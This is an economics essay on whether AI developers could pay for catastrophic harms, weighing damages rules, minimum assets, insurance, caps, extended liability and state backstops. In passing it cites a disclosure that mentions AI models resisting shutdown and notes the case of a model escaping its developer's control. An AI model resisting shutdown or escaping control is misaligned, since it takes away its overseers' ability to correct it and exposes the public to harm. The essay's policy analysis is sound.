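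The condition is easier to meet when very large accidents are a small share of all accidents. Suppose 99 accidents in 100 do $1 million of harm and the other does $10 billion. The mean harm is about $101 million. A firm with $200 million could pay for only 2% of the large accident, and with ordinary damages it would pay about $3 million per accident on average. But a court could make it bear the whole risk by charging $101 million for every accident. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages for AI developers on this principle.

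Raising damages for small accidents works only if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent large ones. Suppose the firm with 600 could instead spend 20 on a precaution that halves the chance of a large accident, from 5% to 2.5%, but does nothing about small ones. The precaution prevents 22.50 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But the firm would save only 2.5% of its 600, or 15, which is too little to justify spending 20, and raising the award for small accidents wouldn't change that.

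### Average compensation

Dari Mattiacci and de Geest point out that a court can get the same result more simply by always setting damages equal to the mean harm. In the example, the court would award 500 for each accident, whether the harm was 100 or 900. The firm with assets of 600 can always pay this, and the precaution again saves it 25.

With average compensation, the court doesn't have to find out what the firm owns, because 500 is also the right average for a richer firm. It also doesn't have to measure the harm in each case. There are fewer bankruptcies too, since this firm always has 100 left, whereas ordinary damages bankrupt it in half of its accidents. Raising the award for small accidents doesn't prevent those bankruptcies, because a large accident still takes everything the firm has.

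Victims of a small accident receive 500 for a loss of 100, but victims of a large one receive 500 for a loss of 900, less than the 600 that ordinary damages would have given them. Arlen warns that victims who expect too much compensation may take less care, but adds that legal fees absorb much of any excess.

One answer is to separate what the injurer pays from what the victim gets. Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, study such a system for a different purpose, saving on legal costs. They would lower the victim's award to reduce the number of lawsuits, and make the defendant pay as much as possible so that deterrence need not weaken. In the chemical example, the state could keep the surplus of 400 from each small accident and use it to cover the shortfall of 400 from each large one. Small and large accidents are equally common, so the state would break even over time.

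The case for average compensation also depends on firms being unable to tell in advance how much harm they would do. Arlen reports Kaplow and Shavell's result that average damages deter such firms as well as exact damages would, so spending money to measure each loss does not improve deterrence. The result changes if firms know more. Suppose half the plants are next to a town, where every accident does 900 of harm, and half are in remote places, where it does 100, so average damages are 500. A precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points would then save any owner 25 in expected damages. The owner of a remote plant would take it at a cost of 20, even though it prevents only 5 of expected harm there. If it cost 30, the owner of a plant near the town would refuse it, even though it would prevent 45 of expected harm.

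A court could correct this by using a separate average for each kind of plant. But the average harm near the town is 900, which the firm with assets of 600 can't pay in full. So average compensation can make up for a firm's missing assets only to the extent that the size of its accidents is due to luck.

### When higher damages make firms less careful

Higher damages weaken a judgment-proof firm's incentive to take care when care makes accidents smaller. The containment system in the earlier example cost 50 and cut the harm from 5,000 to 200 in an accident that had a 10% chance of happening. A firm with assets of 600 didn't buy it when damages equalled the harm.

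| Damages as a share of the harm | Firm's cost with the system | Firm's cost without it | Does it buy the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200% | 90 | 60 | No |
| 100% | 70 | 60 | No |
| 40% | 58 | 60 | Yes |
| 10% | 52 | 50 | No |

Doubling the damages raises only the cost of being careful. After an accident, the firm would owe 400 instead of 200 if it had the system, but it would still lose its 600 in assets if it didn't. Doubling can even make a richer firm stop being careful. A firm with assets of 800 buys the system under ordinary damages, because its expected cost is 70 with the system and 80 without it, but doesn't buy it under doubled damages.

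Damages at 40% of the harm have the opposite effect. The careful firm owes 80 after an accident, so its expected cost is 58. The careless firm would owe 2,000 and still lose everything. Victims also gain from the lower damages, because their expected uncompensated harm falls from 440 to 12. An accident now causes them a loss of 200, of which the firm pays 80, instead of a loss of 5,000, of which it paid 600.

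A court can get a firm with assets of 600 to adopt the system by setting damages anywhere between about 10.4% and 50% of the harm. Below that range, even a careless firm can pay the damages, and they are too low to justify the system. For the same reason, a firm with assets below about 521 won't adopt the system whatever share of the harm the court chooses.

Average compensation gives the firm no reason to spend money on making the harm smaller, because the firm pays the same amount however large the harm is.

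Boyd and Ingberman's two remedies both depend on how much a precaution saves the firm. The saving is the reduction in each outcome's probability times what the firm pays if that outcome occurs, added up across all outcomes. The precaution in the running example makes both small and large accidents rarer, so raising the payment for either increases the saving. The containment system turns accidents of 5,000 into accidents of 200, so it saves the firm 10% of the difference between the two payments. Since the firm can't pay more than 600 for the large accident, the court can widen that difference only by charging less for the small one.

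This also helps explain why Che and Spier are sceptical of punitive damages. In their general model, more care makes small harms more likely, so an extra charge on small harms penalises the outcome society wants. Their objection is much weaker when care makes all accidents rarer.

### Negligence as a form of lower damages

A proportional cut in damages can discourage worthwhile precautions. Suppose a firm with the containment system could spend another 5 to reduce the remaining harm from 200 to 100. This would prevent 10 of expected harm, but if damages were set at 40% of the harm, it would save the firm only 4.

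Dari Mattiacci and de Geest therefore prefer the negligence rule. They regard it as the most effective kind of undercompensation because it lowers damages only for careful firms. In the containment example, the negligence rule reduces the assets a firm needs from 700 to 500, whereas damages set at 40% of the harm reduce them only to 580.

A fixed deduction would work equally well in this example. If the firm owed only the part of the harm above 200, a careful firm would pay nothing and the court wouldn't have to inspect its precautions. Arlen describes a related idea of Polinsky and Rubinfeld, in which victims bear enough of their own legal costs that they sue only when the harm is large. Both schemes use the size of the harm as a proxy for care, so they work less well when a careful firm can have a large accident through bad luck.

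Where care affects only the chance of an accident, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest recommend negligence with average compensation. In the example with harms of 100 and 900, a careless firm with 250 would pay 100 for a small accident and 250 for a large one under ordinary damages, an average of 175. With a 10% chance of an accident, it expects to pay 17.50, which is less than the price of the precaution. If the court instead charges the average harm of 500 for every accident, the firm loses its full 250 whenever one occurs, so it expects to pay 25 and buys the precaution. Where care also affects the size of the harm, they recommend negligence with ordinary damages, so that a firm pays the difference, if it can, when it lets a small accident become a large one.

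#### When negligence must have caused the accident

The case for negligence is weaker if the court asks whether the missing precaution made any difference. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a negligent defendant can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. The precaution in the running example prevents only half of all accidents. If a careless firm pays only for that half, carelessness adds the same amount to its expected payments as it would under strict liability, and a firm with assets of 600 again skips the precaution.

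This defence hardly matters in the containment example. Without the system, negligence causes 4,800 of the 5,000 in harm, still far more than the firm's assets of 600. So the same legal requirement can remove the advantage of a negligence rule when care affects the chance of an accident but leave it intact when care affects the size of the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that a negligence rule can do worse than strict liability when a firm pays for precautions and damages out of the same assets.

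Courts often can't tell which accidents a precaution would have prevented. In those cases, they could multiply the harm by the probability that negligence caused it, a rule called proportional liability. In the example that probability is 50%, so a careless firm owes 50 for a small accident and 450 for a large one. This spreads the same liability over twice as many accidents, which makes each award small enough that the firm with 600 can pay either in full. It expects to pay 25 per batch if it is careless, so it buys the precaution.

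The next table shows how much a firm needs before it takes the precaution under each rule.

| Rule | Damages based on actual harm | Average compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 700 | 400 |
| Negligence, paying for every accident | 300 | 200 |
| Negligence, paying only for accidents it caused | 700 | 400 |
| Proportional liability | 350 | 200 |

Negligence without the causation defence needs the fewest assets, but it depends on the court setting the right standard. Suppose the court wrongly requires a second device as well, which costs 10 and lowers the chance of an accident from 5% to 4.5%. The device prevents only 2.50 of expected harm. Under negligence, the firm with 600 buys it anyway, because without it the firm would be liable for every accident it had. Under proportional liability, the firm would be liable for only a tenth of the harm if it left out the device, or 2.50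 per batch, so it sensibly doesn't buy it. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009), in *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, conclude that proportional liability is better than the other existing negligence-based rules when injurers may be insolvent and courts may misjudge the standard. It is also better than strict liability as long as the standard isn't too low.

### When firms choose what they can lose

All these remedies take the firm's assets as given. In *Do punitive damages promote deterrence?*, Boyd and Ingberman (1999) instead let firms choose how much to put at risk. Che and Spier cite this work in arguing that higher damages give a firm more reason to shield its assets, since it has more to lose when it is solvent.

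This can undo the benefit for the firm with 600. Suppose it could move all but 100 out of its victims' reach, at a cost of 30 per batch in legal work and more expensive credit. It would then skip the precaution and expect to pay 10 in damages, for a total of 40. If it leaves its assets where they are, it pays 35 under ordinary damages and 45, including the precaution, under average compensation. It therefore moves its assets only under average compensation. The court meant to make the firm careful, but the firm still skips the precaution, has less to pay its victims, and spends 30 per batch on moving its assets.

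The temptation to hide assets depends on how the court raises damages. A firm that can pay for every accident has a cost per batch of 45 whether the court awards the actual harm or the average, so switching to average compensation gives it no new reason to hide assets. If the court doubled every award, the same firm's cost would rise to 70, so a general multiplier gives even solvent firms a reason to become judgment-proof. For firms that are already short of money, though, any remedy that makes them pay more under strict liability increases the gain from holding fewer assets, and the court would have to pair it with a bond or a minimum capital requirement.

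Lower damages slightly reduce a firm's incentive to shield its assets. In the containment example, the firm with assets of 600 could cut its expected payment to 10 per batch by keeping only 100 within reach of a judgment. This would save it 50 per batch under ordinary damages, 48 if damages were 40% of the harm, and 40 under negligence.

### How these remedies compare with an output tax

An output tax is harder than liability to avoid by hiding assets. It can work even if a firm's assets are far below the mean harm, as long as the firm can pay the expected harm in advance.

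When assets do reach the mean harm, average compensation requires the state to have less information, because a court needs to know only how much harm such accidents do on average, while a tax office also needs to know how likely they are. This advantage shrinks if most of the mean comes from very rare accidents. In the example where one accident in 100 does $10 billion of harm, there is a 60% chance that the first 50 accidents will all be small. A court relying on that record would put the mean at $1 million instead of $101 million. To do better, it would have to estimate the chance of a disaster it had never seen, much as a tax office would.

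The other remedies require the court to have more information. To raise the award for small accidents by the right amount, the court must know the firm's assets and the whole range of possible harms. To lower damages by the right share, it must know the firm's assets, the cost of the precaution and the chance of an accident. Under negligence, the court must again judge the firm's precautions.

The policies also differ in their effects on care and on activity. Suppose 150 firms can each produce one batch, and the earnings from these batches are spread evenly between 0 and 150. As before, an accident does either 100 or 900 of harm. The table shows society's total gain, and each column heading gives the assets that every firm has left after paying any tax. The largest possible gain is 5,513.

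| Policy | Assets of 600 | Assets of 300 | Assets of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, ordinary damages | 4,888 | 4,550 | 4,200 |
| Strict liability, average compensation | 5,513 | 4,800 | 4,200 |
| Negligence, average compensation | 5,200 | 5,200 | 4,200 |
| Flat tax of 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Negligence, average compensation and a tax of 25 | 5,513 | 5,513 | 4,888 |

With assets of 600, average compensation gets both care and output right, while the flat tax leaves firms careless. With assets of 300, which is less than the mean harm, firms no longer take the precaution under strict liability. They still take it under negligence, although careful firms again produce too much. With assets of 100, no damages rule makes a difference, and the flat tax is best.

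The flat tax compares much worse when care makes accidents smaller. In the containment example, the tax would have to be 500, the expected harm from a firm without the system. None of the 150 batches earns that much, so society would gain nothing. With damages at 40% of the harm, firms with assets of 600 would install the system and society would gain 3,128. But if the firms had only 500, the same damages would lead them all to go without the system and make every batch that earned more than 50. Each batch would cause an expected harm of 500, so a tax that shut the firms down would be far better.

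A tax can also cover the harm that adjusted damages leave unpaid. The firm with assets of 450 is 50 short of the mean harm. With average compensation, it takes the precaution and has a 5% chance of an accident, so a tax of 2.50 covers the expected shortfall and brings its cost to the right level of 45. With ordinary damages, the same firm would skip the precaution, have a 10% chance of an accident, and leave an average of 225 unpaid when one happened. A tax of 22.50 would cover that expected shortfall but wouldn't make the firm take care. Shavell recommends that damages in a combined system equal the harm, but his models don't include firms that can pay for small accidents but not large ones. For such firms, damages above the harm in small cases can replace part of the tax and, unlike a flat tax, they reward care.

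## Could AI developers pay for the worst harm they might cause?

The richest AI developers could now pay for a disaster that caused $20 billion in harm, and a few could probably pay for one that caused $200 billion. None could pay for one that caused $10 trillion. Whether a developer is judgment-proof therefore depends on the size of the harm.

### What harms are under discussion

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to tell investors about its risks before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It mentioned people using its models to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and models that resist being shut down.

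Lawmakers have used much lower thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Several developers could easily pay $1 billion.

A pandemic started with the help of AI could cause trillions of dollars in harm. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States alone $16 trillion, counting lost output and the value of lives and health. Harm of $10 trillion is therefore extreme but has a recent precedent. Liability could not make a developer pay for human extinction, because no victims or courts would remain.

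### What Anthropic could pay

Anthropic's share sale makes it the easiest of the start-ups to examine. Its market value was about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A court can't collect that sum, because the shares belong to shareholders and their price depends on the future profits investors expect. The company could sell new shares to pay the damages from a moderate accident, but hardly anyone would buy them if it owed $10 trillion.

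Cash is a better guide to what a developer could pay. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), citing the company's November securities filing, reports that Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September. Fortune's account of the same filing, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), gives a higher figure, $146.6 billion, because it includes a credit line that the company might not be able to use after a disaster. The share sale and a private placement then raised cash and short-term investments to about $237 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO* notes that only Berkshire Hathaway and Google's parent company, Alphabet, held more.

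Much of this money is already committed. Anthropic has agreed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with about $70 billion due in the twelve months after September and half of the total due before the end of 2030. It plans to pay mostly from future revenue, but in the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) warns that the company could struggle to meet its commitments if demand for its products levels off. Anthropic's payment limit could then fall quickly, even without an accident.

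Suppliers could also compete with victims for a bankrupt developer's remaining assets. Suppose the developer has $200 billion and owes $1 trillion to victims and $500 billion to suppliers. If all these claims rank equally, the victims receive two thirds of the money, or about $133 billion. Not every commitment to a supplier would become such a claim, since the supplier could often sell the same computing capacity to someone else.

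If a developer causes an accident, the victims can't ask a court to sell equipment that the developer leases rather than owns. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. New York's taxi owners protected their medallions by borrowing against them, and leasing has a similar effect even when a firm does it for ordinary commercial reasons.

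| Anthropic's figure | Amount | Use to victims after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Market value, 19 November | $1,300 billion | Indirect, if investors would still buy new shares |
| Cash and short-term investments after the share sale | About $237 billion | A court could reach whatever remained |
| Credit line, 30 September | About $15 billion | Only if the company could still draw on it |
| Spending commitments | $895 billion | None, and suppliers might claim part of the cash |

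Market value still matters for deterrence. Bankruptcy would wipe out the shareholders' whole stake, so they have $1.3 trillion to lose, even though victims could never collect that much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the related criticism that the standard model counts a firm's current assets but ignores its future profits. But a disaster might destroy most of a company's market value even without a lawsuit, as customers left and regulators stepped in. In that case, the prospect of that loss would encourage care under any liability rule, and liability would add only the threat of losing the remaining assets.

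### Richer and poorer developers

Large diversified firms have more to lose than their AI business. Alphabet earned $40.6 billion in operating income in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $127.6 billion, half of which came from search and related advertising, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). It could pay $20 billion out of two months' operating income, but at that rate it would need more than 60 years to earn $10 trillion.

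Even Alphabet's profits overstate its ability to pay. Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre* (2026) puts its net profit for the first nine months at $200.9 billion. That is too high to have come from operations alone, so much of it must have come from gains on investments, which markets can reverse, as they partly did in the third quarter. Alphabet's spending on data centres and other equipment that quarter exceeded the cash from its operations by $9.1 billion. Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) reports that the company also has commitments of $1.08 trillion. However, a company that owns its data centres has assets a court could sell.

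A diversified firm can also shield its other businesses from liability by putting its AI work in a subsidiary. The subsidiary might then take less care, as plants did after the *Bestfoods* decision protected their parent companies. However, customers and regulators might still hold the parent responsible.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was still privately held when Anthropic went public. The Paypers reports that OpenAI told investors its revenue had reached an annual rate of $50 billion and that it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. These figures suggest that OpenAI could raise a great deal of money in good times, but they are weak evidence of what it could pay after a disaster.

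Small start-ups are judgment-proof for large accidents. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, in mid-2025 the Canadian developer Cohere had annual revenue of about $100 million and the French developer Mistral about $30 million. Damages of $20 billion would have been 200 times Cohere's annual revenue.

The gap can be even wider for firms that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run on their own computers. The publisher may earn nothing from a copy that someone later misuses, so its assets need not grow as the model spreads. Suppose a publisher has $1 billion in assets and a model with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. It would expect to pay $1 million a year in damages, while the expected harm would be $10 billion a year. It might pay even less if victims couldn't show whose model an attacker had used, or if it had no assets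 in their country. The publisher also can't recall the copies, so it has to take nearly all its precautions before release.

### The $20 billion test

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout asks whether leading developers could pay an unexpected liability of $20 billion. Trout chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company. The largest individual policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies combine several.

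He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay. Each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and a market value of at least a trillion dollars. He thought many of the start-ups would probably go bankrupt. Anthropic was a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money, and OpenAI's case was unclear because frightened investors might sell instead. xAI looked safer than most start-ups because it had a large supercomputer and the backing of Elon Musk, the world's richest man.

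The answer for Anthropic has changed since Trout wrote. Investors then valued it at about $60 billion, so $20 billion was about a third of its value. By late November 2026, $20 billion was less than a tenth of its cash. The richest start-ups could now easily pay that much, but the smaller ones probably still could not.

Trout's earlier work treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem, but he later concluded, to his surprise, that other problems matter more, including the race for market share and overconfident founders. That conclusion is reasonable for harms of up to $20 billion, but the test can't support it for much larger ones because it uses the limit of commercial insurance as a stand-in for the harm. A pandemic could do hundreds of times that much damage.

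### A hypothetical developer

Suppose a developer has assets of $200 billion and a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. These numbers were chosen for simplicity. The asset figure is close to Anthropic's cash after its share sale, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability.

With a 0.1% annual chance of $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. The developer can lose only $200 billion, so its expected liability is $0.2 billion a year, or 2% of the expected harm. This share would be the same at any other probability, because it equals the developer's assets divided by the harm.

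A precaution that halved the chance of an accident would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, the developer would buy it only if it cost $0.1 billion a year or less. If it cost $1 billion a year, the developer would need assets of $2 trillion before liability made it worth buying. A negligence rule could induce spending of up to $0.2 billion a year, because a careful developer would avoid its whole expected liability, but that is still less than $1 billion.

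Precautions that limit the damage face a similar obstacle. Suppose that for $1 billion a year the developer could maintain a system that detected dangerous uses of its models and stopped them quickly, cutting the harm to $100 billion, which the developer could pay in full. Its expected cost would be $1.1 billion a year with the system and $0.2 billion without it, so it would choose not to maintain the system. By the formula for such precautions, the developer would need assets of $1.1 trillion for the system to be worth its cost.

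Counting the developer's market value narrows the gap between what reducing the risk is worth to its owners and what it is worth to society, but doesn't close it. If the owners stood to lose $1.3 trillion, halving the risk would be worth $0.65 billion a year to them, about an eighth of what it would be worth to society. The model leaves out that managers may also care about the victims and about their own reputations and survival.

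### Legal limits on what developers owe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, bars member states from capping a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. The old directive, from 1985, allowed such caps if they were at least €70 million, and Germany set one at €85 million. The new directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

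The directive covers less than the full social harm of a disaster. Only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A business that lost income would have to rely on national law. Claimants must show that the product was defective, although the directive makes this easier in technically complex cases. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The directive also does not require developers to hold assets or insurance, so victims could still collect at most $200 billion from the hypothetical developer.

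The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. This would have made developers less likely to escape suit, but it would not have changed the limit on how much they could pay.

In the United States, victims would rely mainly on state tort law, which generally doesn't cap total compensation for a catastrophe. But they might not win. If a terrorist misused a model, for instance, the developer could argue that the terrorist alone was responsible. California's 2025 transparency law lets the state seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of its reporting rules, but these are separate from damages and far too small to affect the calculation for the hypothetical developer.

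Some American bills introduced in 2025 would expand AI developers' liability, while others would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law and would restrict contract terms that waive such claims. The RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided that the developers published certain information about their models. California's SB 813, as introduced, offered developers a defence in some injury cases if an approved private body had certified their models. Rhode Island's S 358 would have extended developers' liability for injuries to people who don't use their models.

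Bills that create a new right to sue make a developer more likely to have to pay, but only up to the value of its assets. If a bill instead creates a defence, it can reduce the developer's expected payment to zero, even when the developer has plenty of money. Neither kind of bill enables the hypothetical developer to pay more than $200 billion, so covering harm above that amount would require more money from the developer or someone else.

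### What different remedies would add

The table applies several such remedies to the hypothetical developer. The last column shows the total that everyone who would have to pay after an accident would save each year if the developer halved the risk. Society as a whole would save $5 billion a year.

| Who pays after an accident | Payment limit | Expected payment per year | Yearly saving from halving the risk |
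|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | $200 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Developer and insurers with $20 billion of cover | $220 billion | $0.22 billion | $0.11 billion |
| Developer and partners with $800 billion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Five such developers together | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Developer and a government that covers the rest | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion |

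### Minimum assets

The most direct remedy is to forbid a firm from operating unless it has a minimum amount of assets. Shavell studied this remedy in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (2005). The requirement gives firms that meet it a stronger reason to take care, because they risk their own money. But it also keeps out poorer firms, including some whose activities are worth the risk.

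In the chemical example, requiring firms to have assets of at least 400 ensures that every firm in the industry takes the precaution. It also bars a firm with assets of 300 whose batch would earn 120. That firm would have skipped the precaution and caused expected harm of 100, but society would still have gained 20 from the batch.

No asset requirement could ensure that AI developers could pay for $10 trillion in harm, because no company has that much. A requirement of $200 billion would leave only a handful of firms in the business. Anthropic could not have met it in mid-2025. Supporters could reply that the rule would only need to cover the most capable models, whose developers already raise enormous sums, and that smaller firms could find a rich partner. The industry would still become more concentrated, and a firm that just met the requirement would bear only 2% of the hypothetical $10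 trillion harm.

Trout thinks the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Shavell's model implies much the same for a disaster this large. If the hypothetical developer had another $80 billion in assets, halving the risk would be worth only $40 million a year more to it.

### Compulsory insurance

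Insurance can increase how much a firm can pay for harm without requiring the firm to own that much. Shavell (2005) concludes that compulsory insurance is better than an asset requirement if insurers can see how careful a firm is and price its policy accordingly. It then leads firms to take care without excluding those that have few assets but can pay the premium. If insurers can't observe care, insurance may leave a firm less careful than before.

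Requiring insurance could greatly increase the amount a small start-up can pay for harm. A firm with $1 billion that had to buy $20 billion of cover could pay up to $21 billion. Texas required oil producers to post bonds, which drove out weak firms and reduced pollution. This suggests that such rules can work when insurers can cover the likely damage.

The same $20 billion of cover makes almost no difference for the hypothetical developer. American property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion of capital to cover every kind of claim, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. If they used all of it to cover one AI developer, more than four fifths of the $10 trillion would still be unpaid.

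Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* adds that insurers are drafting broad exclusions for AI but also starting to sell AI-specific policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of liability policy.

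Insurers took a similar course with cyberattacks. At first they unintentionally covered some attacks under ordinary policies, then they wrote exclusions, and finally they sold separate cover. AI insurance may develop the same way. But insurers who cover ordinary AI errors wouldn't necessarily cover pandemics or attacks on many companies at once, which could ruin an insurer.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends that an insurance mandate focus on catastrophes and leave routine accidents to the market. The paper also recommends encouraging the largest AI developers to form a specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. Developers would be barred from insuring only with a company they own themselves, because that provides no outside money and no independent check on their precautions.

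### A cap with insurance behind it

An earlier proposal, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024), borrowed several features from nuclear law. Developers would be strictly liable for incidents that caused a catastrophe or could easily have caused one. They alone would be liable, up to a cap, and they would have to carry insurance.

Trout points out that a firm's solvency already limits what it pays, so a liability cap set well above its assets, with insurance to match, raises the amount available. Insurers also need to know the most they could lose before they will offer cover. If only the developer is liable, several companies don't each have to insure against the same disaster.

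Trout argues that a cap much above $200 billion would do little to make developers more careful, because there may be few further precautions worth taking against such rare disasters. A higher cap would mainly raise premiums and reduce AI development, and he thinks AI may benefit the public in ways that developers aren't paid for.

The size of AI businesses gives some reason to doubt the first part of this argument. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $190 million a day. If the hypothetical developer had the same revenue, halving its risk would be worth about half a day's sales to the developer and nearly four weeks' sales to society. A developer can delay a release to do more testing, restrict who may use a model, or spend more on security, and it can do more or less of each. Some useful precautions very likely cost more than half a day's sales.

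If AI greatly benefits people who never pay the developer, charging developers for all the harm without crediting them for those benefits could shrink the industry too much. But anyone who uses this argument to justify a lower cap needs some estimate of the benefits, and subsidizing the beneficial uses might be better.

A fixed cap can also become outdated. In 2024, a $200 billion cap would have been far more than Anthropic could pay. By the end of November 2026, the company had more than that in cash, so the cap could have reduced what victims would receive. A law could avoid this by setting the cap as a multiple of each developer's assets, but then developers would gain by keeping their assets low.

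Making only the developer liable also has a drawback, because companies that deploy a model would no longer face lawsuits for using it carelessly. Trout replies that developers are usually the ones who can prevent harm most cheaply, especially as models act with less human direction. This argument is stronger when a model escapes its developer's control than when a customer connects one to a power grid without safeguards.

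### Making financiers and partners pay

If a developer can't pay for all the harm it causes, a law could make its lenders, large shareholders or business partners pay the rest. *From Pigou to Extended Liability* (Tirole, 2010) considers such rules, known as extended liability. These parties bring extra money and gain a reason to check how the developer behaves.

AI developers depend on a few very rich partners. Anthropic's suppliers include Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom, and some already guarantee parts of its spending. In the $63 billion leasing deal, Broadcom agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion, if Anthropic failed to pay. The victims of an accident would have no such guarantor. The deal also shows that large companies will guarantee a developer's debts when they gain from its business.

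In the hypothetical case, partners who could pay $800 billion would raise the limit on payment to $1 trillion. Together they would save $0.4 billion a year if the developer halved its risk, so they could make precautions a condition of supplying it. The developer and its partners would still bear only a tenth of the harm.

Extended liability could also make the developer less careful, because partners might charge it more to cover their own risk, as the lender does in Che and Spier's taxi example. A chip supplier may also be unable to judge whether a model is safe, and it could avoid the risk by refusing to lend or by selling through a separate company. These objections are weaker for a cloud provider that runs the model on its own computers, or for an investor with access to the developer's safety tests. Such partners can see how careful the developer is, so there is a stronger case for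 a narrow rule aimed at them than for one that covers every lender.

One accident could also ruin several companies. UA.News reports that the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh told Fortune that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Extended liability would add to that concentration, and an AI disaster might cut the value of all the partners at once.

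### Making AI firms pay for each other

Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay in full, the other leading developers should have to cover the rest. Unlike most lenders, these firms understand the technology well enough to judge one another's precautions.

Suppose five developers each have $200 billion and the same yearly risk. An accident at any of them would cost the group $1 trillion. Halving the risk at one firm would save that firm $0.1 billion a year, as before, and the other four $0.1 billion each. The firm's own incentive hasn't changed, so the scheme improves care only if the others have the right to inspect its work and some way to reward or punish it.

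In the nuclear industry, plant owners share the cost of a large accident, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects their plants and spreads good practice. Trout describes how the institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer removed by telling the company's board and the regulator about warnings that managers had ignored. The shared cost can't fully explain this oversight, because owners also feared for the industry's reputation and knew that the government might impose stricter rules.

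AI developers may find it harder than nuclear utilities to supervise each other, because they compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, whereas utilities mostly sell power in separate regions. Rivals with a say over when a firm may release a model could also use it to hold back a competitor, which competition authorities would dislike. An independent inspection body could keep each developer's secrets from the others and reduce both problems.

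Careful firms might still object to paying for careless ones. If all five had equal assets, a single $10 trillion accident would bankrupt them all. Limiting each firm's share would prevent that, but it would also give each firm less reason to watch the others. Publishers of open-weight models in other countries could stay out of the scheme.

### The state as last insurer

Only a government could cover most of the remaining harm. In the hypothetical case, the government would insure the $9.8 trillion that the developer couldn't pay, and a fair premium would be $9.8 billion a year. If the premium fell in proportion to the risk, halving the chance of an accident would save the developer $4.9 billion in premiums and $0.1 billion in expected damages, which would give it the right incentive to take care. With a flat premium, it would save only the $0.1 billion.

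The developer might well be able to afford $9.8 billion, which is about a seventh of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. But it would be a heavy charge for a company that was barely breaking even.

Political pressure could keep the premium too low. Developers who expect the government to compensate victims anyway have no reason to ask for cover at a fair price, and lawmakers who want a strong domestic AI industry may prefer to charge less. The premium might also fail to reflect how much care a developer takes, which was a problem with the fees for nuclear indemnity. Trout proposes surveying experts, but this method has not yet been shown to distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 0.05% one.

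It is also doubtful whether a government could keep its promise to pay after a $10 trillion disaster, about a third of a year's output in the United States. Breaking that promise would be terrible for the victims, but it wouldn't remove the developer's incentive, which comes from paying the premium beforehand. Trout accepts that for disasters too large for anyone to compensate, the premium is in effect a Pigouvian tax.

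## Can punitive damages for small AI accidents stand in for catastrophes?

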